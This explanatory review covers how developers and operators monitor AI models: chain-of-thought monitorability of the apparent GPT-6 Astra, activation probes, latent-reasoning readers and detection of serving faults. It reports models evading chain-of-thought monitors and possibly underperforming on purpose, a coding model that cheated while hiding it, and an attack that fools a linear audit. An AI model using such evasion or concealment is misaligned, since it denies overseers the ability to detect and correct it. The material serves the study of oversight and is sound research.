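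Comparing chains of equal length shows whether a chain of a given size has become less informative, but an operator needs to know what a monitor will see at the setting the service uses. At medium reasoning effort, Astra's chains were much shorter than Sol's, and its scores were lower on almost all the tests.

In a few tests, the gap remained even for long chains of thought. In one, which resembles the case of the pharmacist's note, the model receives a patient's symptoms and data, sometimes with the patient's own diagnosis. That diagnosis shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's chain of thought gave a justification that looked independent of the diagnosis. Astra's final answers, however, acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. A monitor that read only the chain of thought would have missed these acknowledgments.

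When instructed to avoid detection, Astra evaded monitors that read only the chain of thought more often than Sol did. Monitors that were built for a particular test and also saw Astra's actions usually caught sabotage, but OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra deliberately underperforming. It found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a hard problem inside unrelated text. Astra was instructed to misbehave in most of these tests, and in OpenAI's other tests, it was less likely than Sol to break safety rules. OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit, which it does not specify, without new ways to show that a model is well aligned.

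### The view from the UK AI Security Institute

AISI had been concerned about this before Astra. In May 2026 its staff published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), on how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. AISI found that Astra's abilities could allow it to evade monitoring, but did not test whether it does so and makes no claim about how monitorable the model is overall. AISI had limited time and could not complete tests in which Astra acted through tools.

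AISI could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, although it was more compressed than that of earlier models and contained more phrases with no clear meaning. Access is a more immediate problem for operators, because outside users of the model get summaries instead of the raw text. In AISI's longest simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of these summaries were missing. Guan and colleagues had earlier excluded recent Gemini and Claude models from their comparison because the models' developers also share only summaries. An operator of such a service may therefore have no chain of thought to monitor, even if the original is readable.

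A later AISI test raises doubts about whether seeing the raw reasoning always helps a monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, monitoring GPT-6 Astra in a security simulation, missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The reasoning may have made the violations sound legitimate, or models from the same family may share blind spots, a risk that AISI points out.

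This result conflicts with Guan and colleagues' finding that monitors generally do best when they see everything. Its weight is hard to judge because OpenAI has not published the number of cases or explained the decline. OpenAI had also temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models, which AISI says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. An operator can at least test a monitor with and without the reasoning on cases with known verdicts, and keep the version that misses less.

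### The dispute over the cause

If monitorability falls simply because models become more capable, developers will find it hard to restore. A decline caused by a training method or design choice would be easier to reverse. In September, OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning by grading it in training, and quite confident that architectural changes did not explain the rise in controllability. As controllability rose, so did Astra's ability to work without written reasoning.

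*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that capability explains much of the decline but argues that something else must have contributed. Reinforcement learning reduced controllability in the March study but increased it in Astra. Astra also makes limited use of recurrent depth, a design that lets a network repeat some of its internal processing before it writes a token. Its training data may also have included many descriptions of AI companies monitoring chains of thought.

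These suspicions are reasonable, but none is evidence of a cause. The essay also relies on a trend under which Astra's general ability would imply a time horizon of 5 to 9 minutes without written reasoning, whereas AISI measured 30.9 minutes. If Astra had seen some of the problems before, part of that gap is not real.

OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some earlier models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write such reasoning regardless of what it actually does. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability in these models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern added by the accidental grading. The incidents show that a developer can grade reasoning without intending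 to, but they don't explain Astra's results.

Some evidence also suggests that monitorability need not fall as capability rises. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and inconsistent relation between the two in small open models. For Qwen3-4B, higher ability went with lower monitorability in maths but higher monitorability in coding. However, models of this size are far from the frontier, so these results can hardly settle what happened to Astra.

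In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers linked the loss of transparency to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computation, as well as to growing capability. This explanation is broader than the one OpenAI gave in September, although the September statement about architecture concerned only controllability. It also leaves more room for developers to address the problem.

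In separate trials in the same study, models with more control over their reasoning were not more successful at evading monitors, so the researchers treat controllability as an indirect sign of risk. A low score still provides some reassurance. Astra's high score removes that reassurance, but it does not prove that the model hides anything in ordinary use.

A model may also reason differently when it recognises a test, which makes test scores a less certain guide to deployed behaviour. Exame describes OpenAI research from November on how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. In one test they did so in 57% to 84% of attempts, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 24% of the real sessions examined in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

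### Training a model to be easier to monitor

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, try to restore monitorability by changing the model. They published their method in October, before OpenAI's study of the causes. It rewards a chain of thought for making the model's output more predictable, using a quantity called conditional mutual information. For a prompt x, the model writes n chains z₁, …, zₙ, each followed by an output. The reward for chain zᵢ with output oᵢ is

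rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

where π is the probability that the model assigns to an output and |oᵢ| is the output's length. The reward is high if the output is likely after its own chain but unlikely after the others.

Suppose the model writes four chains about the medicine label, reading the dose as 5 mg in two and as 8 mg in the other two. If it gives "10 mg" a probability of 0.9 after each 5 mg chain and 0.1 after each 8 mg chain, the average is 0.5. Before the adjustment for length, the reward for a chain with the 5 mg reading and the answer "10 mg" is log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. A model that copies the pharmacist's note gives "10 mg" the same probability after every chain, so its reward is zero.

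The example also shows two limits of the reward. First, if all four chains correctly read 5 mg, the reward is again zero because every chain predicts the same answer, so the method can learn only from prompts on which different chains lead to different outputs. Second, a chain that misreads the label as 8 mg and answers 16 mg gets the same reward as a correct one, so the reward does not improve grounding.

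Anwar and colleagues add two safeguards. The first gives no extra reward for improving chains that are already in the most informative quarter, so training concentrates on the rest. The second penalises the model if the outputs that follow a given chain drift too far from those of the original model. Without this penalty, the model could get rewards by giving ordinary phrases a private meaning. The training uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

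In one experiment, researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks while concealing this in its chain of thought. They retrained it with and without the limit on drift, then had a separate monitor read the chains of thought. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| Version | Solutions that cheat | Solutions that really work | Cheating caught | False alarms | g-mean² |
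|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
| Retrained without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 0.44 |
| Retrained with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.36 |

The version without the limit is easier to monitor as measured by g-mean². But it sets off five times as many false alarms and solves fewer than half as many problems, so most operators would probably prefer the version with the limit, as Anwar and colleagues do.

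Retraining with the limit reduced undetected cheating from about 85 in 100 solutions to about 17. Most of that drop came from the model cheating less often, which would have reduced the figure to about 26 even if the monitor had still caught only 1.4% of the cheating. The rest came from the monitor catching a larger share. Anwar and colleagues call the first effect replacing the behaviour and the second revealing it. Both are useful, but only revealing the behaviour improves monitoring.

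In a second experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to write shorter reasoning chains. A judge model rated how complete and understandable the chains were, and the average rating on a set of hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Retraining recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the saving in tokens. On competition maths, which was not part of the training, it recovered only 24% and kept 73%. Anwar and colleagues claim in their summary that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability, but the maths result falls well short of that.

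*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), also from October, tests three other training methods, one of which rewards the model according to a monitor's verdicts. All three generally improved monitorability, though the size of the improvement varied with the model and the monitor. The researchers scored the results with the minimum rule of Guan and colleagues and with a second way of calculating TPR, and on some tasks the two scores led to different conclusions. If a developer reports an improvement on only one of them, it may reflect how the score is calculated rather than a change in monitorability.

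### What the tests leave open for images

In the part of OpenAI's monitorability tests that came closest to involving images, Guan and colleagues removed the charts from questions in CharXiv, a chart benchmark, and checked whether models admitted that they could not do the task. They scored these questions together with two other sets of impossible tasks. Monitors missed more in this group than in any other outcome-property test, probably because a model can pretend to have completed a task without planning it in writing. Because the three sets have only a joint score, it is unknown how many of the misses involved missing charts. But Asadi and colleagues found that false claims about absent images are common in VLMs, and OpenAI's tests suggest that reading the chain of thought is a poor way to catch them.

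The image tests in the Astra system card measure whether the model responds safely to harmful requests. The controllability tests draw partly on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, some of which include images. OpenAI does not say whether it kept the questions with images, and gives no separate score for them.

None of these scores can therefore show how monitorable a model is when its answer depends on an image. There is some reason to expect lower scores in that case, because reading a printed digit needs no written steps, and in the text tests, monitoring was weakest where reasoning chains were short or unnecessary. The hint experiments on open VLMs also suggest this. Results for chart problems with many steps might be closer to those for text.

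Those experiments also show that intervention tests work with images. A developer could score a frontier model the same way, using labels with and without a misleading note or labels that differ only in the printed dose.

Such a test needs the raw chain of thought, so only the developer, or the operator of an open model, could currently run it properly. OpenAI no longer relies only on what its models write. The first layer of its monitoring now examines the model's internal activations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

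## Monitoring a model through its internal activations

A model computes activations whether or not it writes any reasoning, so they become more useful to a monitor as chains of thought get shorter. At each layer, the language model inside a VLM represents every token, including visual tokens, as a vector of several thousand numbers. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning, so a monitor has to learn which patterns correlate with the property it is meant to detect.

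### How a linear probe works

The simplest such monitor is a linear probe. From an activation vector h it computes

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The vector w has one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function σ converts w·h + b to a score between 0 and 1. If h had only two entries, (2, −1), with w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, then w·h + b would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the score would be σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82.

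To train a probe that detects when a VLM has ignored the image, a developer runs the VLM on examples labelled y = 1 (ignored) or y = 0 (used) and saves the activations from one layer, often averaged over the tokens of the response. Training then adjusts w and b to minimise the average of

−y log(score) − (1 − y) log(1 − score)

which pushes the scores towards the labels. The VLM itself does not change.

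The probe also needs a threshold for raising an alarm, which the developer can set using the same ranking argument as conformal prediction. The developer scores 999 new sound cases and has the probe raise an alarm only for scores above the tenth highest. If the next sound case is exchangeable with these, the probability of a false alarm is at most 10/1,000, or 1%, but this guarantee doesn't limit how often the probe misses an unsound case.

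A probe takes almost no computation. It needs about 8,000 operations for a vector of 4,096 numbers, whereas a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations to generate one token.

### Detecting unused images

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, trained probes on two open VLMs to detect answers that did not depend on the image. Nobody can observe this directly, so they compared each response with what the model said without the image. They labelled the original response a mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words, and genuine if it said that it could not answer without the image. They left out unclear cases.

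A probe trained on such labels might learn to recognise topics. To prevent this, the researchers reworded each question and looked for pairs of versions about the same image that received opposite labels. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained on these pairs; guessing would give 50%. The text classifier uses only the words of the response.

| Model and questions | Linear probe | Text classifier | Probe on the difference between runs with and without the image |
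|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, radiology | 75.0% | 61.9% | 97.4% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, college subjects | 65.0% | 57.7% | 90.8% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, expert medical questions | 68.0% | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, radiology | 72.0% | 59.1% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, college subjects | 57.8% | 54.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, expert medical questions | 57.2% | 45.5% | 76.2% |

The linear probe beats the text classifier in every row, which suggests that the activations contain information that the words do not. The advantage is often small, though. When the researchers trained on all the labelled examples instead of matched pairs, the text classifier beat the linear probes on all three sets of questions for both models, probably because topic and phrasing revealed the labels.

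The results in the last column are less impressive than they look, because they require a second run without the image, and an operator who has made that run can apply the labelling rule directly, without a probe. The probe could still help with unclear cases, but the tests excluded them.

The study's closest test on unlike data used Qwen3-VL-32B. A probe trained on questions that people could answer without the picture was 61.4% accurate on questions that needed it, and a probe trained on questions that needed the picture was 58.2% accurate on those that didn't. Accuracy was no better when the probes were tested on the same kind of question they were trained on, at 60.0% and 58.0%, so they were too weak to be useful even without a change of question type.

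Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that two different processes produce mirages. A model may answer from the wording of the question, or it may form an internal representation of image content that isn't there. To see how much the wording helps, they calculate

log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on the college subjects and 0.30 on the medical questions, but −0.41 on radiology, where the wording made the correct answer less likely. The probes also did best on radiology, and the researchers hypothesize that this is because most mirages there were of the second kind. If so, an operator may need a separate probe for each process.

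### Detecting invented objects

Labeling whether an object is in a photograph is easier. *CLOSE* (2026) scores each object a VLM mentions, using a linear function of the activations at the first token of the mention. Detection works best with activations from 40% to 60% of the way through the network. *CLOSE* trains its scorer on labels generated from four automatic signals and reaches 90% to 94% of the performance of a probe trained on human labels, but it does use human labels to choose the layers.

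The activations also add information to the model's own answers about whether an object is present. *CLOSE* grouped objects by how confidently LLaVA-1.5 confirmed their presence, then measured how well each method separated real objects from invented ones within a group. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen invented object scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The model's own answer scored between 0.50 and 0.77, and adding the activations raised this to between 0.65 and 0.86.

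More complex probes do not always perform much better. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes a detector for hallucinated words in VLM answers. Replacing its linear layer with a two-layer network improved it only slightly.

Good results on familiar photographs are weak evidence of how well a detector will work on other images. *HaloProbe* (2026) reports the best detection of invented objects on its benchmark, but its test used 500 random images from COCO, the same collection that earlier detectors used. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) uses a more demanding test, training probes on normal images and testing them on counterfactual ones. A pharmacy would need a similar test, such as training probes on one manufacturer's labels and testing them on another's.

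### Decoders that describe activations in words

A probe is trained to answer one fixed question. An activation decoder is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in sentences. LatentQA, for instance, trains a decoder to answer questions about activations, so an operator could ask "Where did the model get the dose?" without training a new probe.

The reply may be fluent but wrong, because the decoder can produce it without using any information about the other model's reasoning. Activations contain much of the input text. Suppose they encode the pharmacist's note, which gives the doubled dose as 10 mg. A decoder asked what the model read on the label could halve that figure and reply "5 mg", even if the model never used the label. It could also rely on general knowledge, for example that people usually take doses from labels.

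*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found, in tests on text, that a language model that saw only the input did as well as activation decoders or better on common datasets for such decoders. A high score on those datasets is therefore no evidence that a decoder reveals anything beyond the prompt. A useful control is to give the decoder blank activations, or activations from another case. If the decoder's reply stays the same, the reply did not come from the activations.

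### Reasoning that is never written down

Latent-reasoning models do part of their reasoning without text. Such a model can feed its last activation vector back in as the next input without first turning it into a token. One method, CODI, trains a model to replace a written chain of thought with a short series of these vectors, so a monitor has no text to read until the answer appears.

*Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents the Calibrated Latent Reader (CLR), a transformer with 17 million parameters that reads these vectors. An operator supplies the possible answers, and CLR gives each a probability rather than writing sentences. The researchers tested it on two small text-only CODI models, based on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, each with six latent steps. The 1,005 test questions were school maths problems.

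One task was to predict which of four numbers the model would give as its final answer. Another was to judge whether a number appears in the reference solution. The last column gives the computation per final-answer query for the GPT-2 model.

| Reader | Final answer, GPT-2 | Final answer, Llama | Number in solution, GPT-2 | Number in solution, Llama | Billion operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
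| No activations | 35.9% | 39.1% | 49.8% | 50.1% | – |
| Linear probe | 53.4% | 54.0% | 50.1% | 50.1% | – |
| Two-layer probe | 58.6% | 58.9% | 68.3% | 62.7% | 0.0009 |
| Attention probe | 65.4% | 57.8% | 72.0% | 66.6% | 0.007 |
| CLR | 76.1% | 72.1% | 76.2% | 74.2% | 0.25 |
| Decoder with 1.7 billion parameters | 76.8% | – | 76.3% | – | 165 |

The first row is the right baseline for the final-answer task. Some options are more plausible than others, so a reader given no activations scores above the 25% expected from guessing.

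The linear probe fails completely on the second task because it adds separate contributions from the activations and the candidate number, so it cannot test whether the two match. CLR processes them together and comes within a point of the decoder while using about 1/650 of the computation.

CLR could predict the GPT-2 model's final answer 63% of the time from the initial state and about 80% of the time by the last steps. The answer was therefore often predictable before the latent reasoning began, which resembles the early commitment that Sánchez Villegas and colleagues found in VLMs.

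A correct prediction on the second task shows only that a number belongs to the reference solution, not that the model used it. CLR's typical error was giving a high probability to numbers that appear in the problem but are not intermediate results.

CLR can also return a conformal set of answers. With a coverage target of 90%, the sets for the GPT-2 model contained its final answer 91.6% of the time and averaged 1.49 of the four options. The two-layer probe's sets averaged 2.16 options for similar coverage. Wang and colleagues then tried 32 changes of conditions, such as calibrating on one collection of maths problems and testing on another. Coverage always stayed within five points of 90%, though it fell more than two points short in six cases. The results are encouraging, but the new problems were still school maths.

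### Detecting hard questions instead of bad reasoning

A hidden-state reward model uses activations to estimate whether a line of reasoning will lead to a right answer, whereas other models rate the written steps. CLUE, a hidden-state reward model, needs hardly any training. It averages the activations of successful and failed runs separately, then checks which average a new run's activations are closer to.

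In the CODI tests, such models predicted fairly well whether the answer would be right if the monitored model stopped immediately. On the GPT-2 version, AUROC was 0.845 for the reward model LTO, 0.834 for the reward model HSRM and 0.830 for CLR, but only 0.575 for CLUE. A two-layer probe that read all the steps so far did best, at 0.857.

These figures may mostly reflect the difficulty of the questions. Wang and colleagues made slightly altered continuations of the same problem and checked whether the readers could tell better ones from worse ones. The readers' judgments had a correlation of only about 0.1 with the true success rates. At least one of 16 continuations was right for 53.3% of problems. Letting a reader choose among them gave the right answer for 41.4% of problems in the best of 90 configurations, while the unaltered model got 42.3% right.

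This limits what an operator can conclude from an alarm. A monitor that has learned that blurred labels usually lead to wrong answers can reasonably send those labels to a pharmacist, but it may not be able to determine whether the model misread a particular label or which of two attempts is better.

### Changes that a probe cannot detect

Wang and colleagues also tested CLR on messages between two copies of Qwen3-4B that exchange key-value caches, the data a model stores for its attention layers, instead of text. The sender states its conclusion publicly as well. The audit asks CLR 16 factual questions about the cache and raises an alarm if the answers don't fit the public statement. In synthetic tests, it detected 93.1% of substituted messages at a false-positive rate of 5.07%, and 83.9% at a false-positive rate of 0.93%. Asking CLR directly whether a message was consistent with the public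 statement gave 51% accuracy, no better than guessing.

The audit failed against an attacker who knew how it worked. When the receiver depended heavily on the message, changing the size of the cache by 1% produced the attacker's answer without raising an alarm in 96.5% of cases.

Part of the problem is mathematical. The audit first compresses the cache m with a linear function f. For any change δ with f(δ) = 0,

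f(m + δ) = f(m) + f(δ) = f(m)

so the audit gets exactly the same input. If f averages over tokens, an attacker can add 1 to one token and subtract 1 from another. The same is true of a linear probe, whose score does not change if h moves in a direction perpendicular to w. Reading more of the model's internal state reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. An attacker who can change only the image has less control over the activations than one who can edit them directly. Even so, an operator should not assume that a probe tested on ordinary errors will also withstand attacks.

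### Information that is present but unused

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, note that a VLM can get a visual question wrong even when the information needed to answer it remains readable inside the model. For example, a probe might find the correct dose, 5 mg, in the activations while the model misreads the dose as 8 mg and answers from that. Finding the correct dose shows that the network encoded it, but not that the answer depends on it.

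Establishing a cause requires changing the activations. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, do this with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measure how small changes in the activations affect the final layer, and average the result over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. With W for the matrix that turns the final layer into scores for each token, the readout is

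lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J h))

where norm rescales the vector and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activations incline the model to say, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had silently chosen a sport, the list included "Soccer". Replacing the soccer direction with the one for rugby made the model report rugby, so that part of the activations did determine the report.

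Huang and Wang extend the lens to vision-language models, with one version for image patches and one for the language model. By changing the concepts these lenses identified, they redirected answers to visual questions that need several reasoning steps. This is better evidence that the model uses those concepts than a probe's accuracy would be, though an operator would still have to repeat such tests for the property they want to monitor.

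The lens also leaves a lot out. The part of the activations it can express in words accounted for at most 10% of their variation. Its output is a list of single tokens that doesn't show how they relate. For the medicine label, the list might contain "5", "10" and "note" without showing which number came from the note.

Automatic computations can bypass this part of the activations. For example, a model can use the length of a line of text to decide where to break it without the length appearing in the readout. Reading a clearly printed digit may be equally automatic. A harmful habit that training has made automatic might not appear in the readout either, so Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens as an addition to other audits and do not claim that it is sufficient for monitoring.

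### What it takes to keep a probe working

All these methods require access to the model's activations. The operator of an open model has this access, but a customer who receives only text from a commercial service has to rely on whatever monitoring the developer provides.

Labeling the data is often the most resource-intensive part of training a probe. A rule like the one in the mirage study is easy to apply, but a probe trained on its labels inherits its mistakes. Interventions can provide better labels but require many more runs of the model.

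An update to the model can invalidate both the monitor's weights and its threshold, because the same activations may no longer mean the same thing. The monitor may not need to be retrained from scratch. When Wang and colleagues moved CLR between the two CODI models, they kept the reader fixed and trained only a small adapter for its input. With 100 to 300 labelled examples, this beat both a two-layer probe and a new CLR trained from scratch, but they tested it only between models that had learned latent reasoning by the same method. The operator also needs new sound cases to reset the threshold, since scores from the old and new models are not exchangeable.

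## Detecting faults in a deployed service

Every check so far assumes that the server runs the intended model correctly. That assumption failed in August and September 2025, when three faults in the software serving Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse for weeks, although nothing was wrong with the models themselves. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the faults in unusual detail but gives no separate figures for requests with images.

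### Three faults at once

| Fault | Effect on the output | Claude models affected | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs and got worse answers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August, first fix on 4 September |
| Output corruption | Tokens that hardly ever fit the context got a high probability | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
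| Token-selection fault | The most probable token sometimes dropped out | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From 25 or 26 August to 4 September (Haiku 3.5) or 12 September (Opus 3) |

The routing error is the only fault for which Anthropic published the share of requests affected. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent more requests to the wrong ones, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The routing was also "sticky", so after one request went to a wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too.

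The output corruption was easier to see. Thai or Chinese characters could appear in the middle of an English answer, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

The third fault involved two bugs. The servers computed token probabilities in 16-bit arithmetic, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits. Two parts of the program could then select different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates. Anthropic noticed the symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 it fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding the second bug. A fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

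In the medicine label example, a model that has written "Twice 5 is" might give "10" a probability of 97%. If the software discards "10", it has to pick from the remaining 3%, and the chain may continue with "12". A monitor that checks each step would correctly report a calculation error, but it could not show that the software caused the error by discarding the model's correct answer.

### Why routine evaluations missed them

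Some faults are obvious because they produce errors. When requests to Claude Fable 5.2 began to fail with errors in November 2026, Anthropic announced the problem at 10:34 and a fix at 10:40 (Anthropic, *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026). A fault that makes a server's answers slightly worse but still fluent is harder to notice, because it doesn't trigger an error message.

The first signs in 2025 were user complaints in early August, which Anthropic could not distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. In a hypothetical service where 1% of correctly routed requests and 2% of misrouted ones lead to a complaint, misrouting 0.8% of requests raises the complaint rate from 1% to only 1.008%. Misrouting 16% raises it to 1.16%, which a large service could notice. Anthropic began investigating in late August, as complaints became more frequent. Complaints jumped on 29 August,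 but Anthropic did not immediately connect the jump to that day's traffic change.

Anthropic's own tests did not show the decline either. Anthropic blames noisy evaluations and notes that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a stray token may not change whether the final answer is marked correct. The faults also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to a single cause. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), initially listed two issues and added Opus 3 to the second only on 12 September. Willison (2025) notes that another serving bug, which Anthropic had reported earlier, had affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

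Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic's controls limit how and when its engineers can read conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback. The engineers could count complaints but often could not read the conversations they needed to reproduce a fault. A pharmacy would have the same problem, because a scanned label can show a patient's name and the chain of thought may repeat it.

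An operator can reduce this conflict by testing the live service with invented labels, which contain nobody's data. Automatic checks can also run on real requests and store only a count of failures. Both methods are good at detecting faults, but finding the cause is harder without the original request, particularly when the fault depends on other requests being processed at the same time. Anthropic promised better tools for debugging problems that users report, without weakening their privacy.

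### Why the same input can give different answers

A service usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so two identical requests can get different answers. Always taking the most probable token removes this randomness but does not make the service fully repeatable. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that results also depend on which program carries out an operation, how many requests are processed together, and the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

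The order matters because computers round. The 16-bit format in which Claude's servers computed probabilities can represent 256 and 258 but not 257, which it rounds to 256. Therefore

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

A server may add the same numbers in a different order when it groups a request with three others than when it groups it with 30. This normally changes the results only slightly. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, the change can affect which one ranks higher, and every later token then depends on different text. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

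Sound servers can also differ from one another, so an operator cannot treat every difference between the live service and a test server as a malfunction. A test server that handles one request at a time may also never reproduce a fault that occurs only at certain batch sizes. The token-selection fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next.

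### How many test questions it takes

The simplest way to detect a decline is to send questions with known answers at regular intervals. To compare two periods with accuracies p₁ and p₂, using different questions in each, an operator needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions per period. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real decline (80% power). For a fall from 80% to 78%,

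n = 7.85 × (0.1600 + 0.1716) / 0.02² ≈ 6,500

The number of questions needed to detect a decline in accuracy grows with the inverse square of the decline, so faults that affect few requests are very hard to find this way. Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were. If their accuracy was 20 points lower, misrouting 0.8% of requests would have lowered the average by 0.16 points, and detecting that would take about 980,000 questions per period. When misrouting peaked at 16% of requests, the average would have fallen by 3.2 points, and about 2,600 questions would have been enough.

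Asking the same questions each time takes fewer. Most of the noise in the first calculation comes from one set of questions being harder than another, and this disappears when the questions stay the same. What remains are the questions that the model gets right in one run and wrong in the other. With b for the share that go from right to wrong and c for the share that go from wrong to right, the number needed is roughly

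n = 7.85 × (b + c) / (b − c)²

| Questions whose result changes (b + c) | Questions needed to detect a two-point fall |
|---|---|
| 33% | 6,500 |
| 10% | 2,000 |
| 4% | 780 |
| 2% | 390 |

In the first row, the model has an independent 80% chance of success each time it answers a question, so repeating questions gains nothing. In the last row, the model is perfectly repeatable, so only the fault changes any results. Real services fall in between. When Felizzi and colleagues repeated an examination without changing anything, 3 of 60 answers changed. The drawback of repeating questions is that the test then measures a decline only on those questions.

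Sticky routing, which sends every request in a session to the same server, can hide a fault from testers. If 0.8% of sessions reach a faulty server, a tester who sends 1,000 questions in one session has a 99.2% chance of never reaching it. If the tester sends each question in a separate session, about eight would reach it.

#### Looking every day

Both formulas assume a single comparison. If an operator runs a new test every day with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰). Dividing the 5% equally among the 30 days keeps the monthly risk to at most 5% but doubles the number of questions needed each day.

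A sequential test lets the operator check the results at any time. It can use the same kind of running total as the drift monitor *WATCH*, described earlier. The operator sends each question to both the live service and a reference server known to work. The total is multiplied by 1.2 when only the live service gets the question wrong and by 0.8 when only the reference server does. If both run the same model equally well, these two outcomes are equally likely, and an alarm set at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off.

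If exactly one of the two servers is right on 10% of questions, and the live service is wrong on 60% of those questions, its accuracy is two points lower than the reference server's. The total then reaches 20 after about 150 such questions on average, or 1,500 questions in all, which takes about a week at 200 a day. The reference server has to answer afresh each time, because if a stored set of answers had scored unusually well by chance, every later run would look like a decline. A customer of a closed model has no reference server, so they can only get a fair baseline by averaging many earlier runs.

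### Comparing outputs without knowing the right answers

Accuracy measures only whether each answer is correct, so two servers that both score 80% may write noticeably different text. A test that compares the texts directly can detect this difference without an answer key.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from a service and from a trusted copy of the model, and test whether both samples could have come from the same distribution. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For answers x, x′ from the service and y, y′ from the trusted copy,

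MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E is the average and k measures the similarity of two answers, for instance by counting the positions at which they have the same token. If the two sources are the same, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from one source, and the result is 0. Say the trusted copy answers "10" in 90% of runs and "12" in the rest, while the service answers "10" in 80%. Counting identical answers gives 0.82 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.74 = 0.02. To see whether a value like this could be chance, the test shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates it.

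With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test detected a range of changes to the model with a median power of 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 produced a different distribution from Meta's published weights. A different distribution is not necessarily worse. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that two sound copies of a model can also differ considerably when they run on different serving software, which can cause false alarms. For smaller models stored at reduced precision, a common way to save money, the test's power stayed below 20%.

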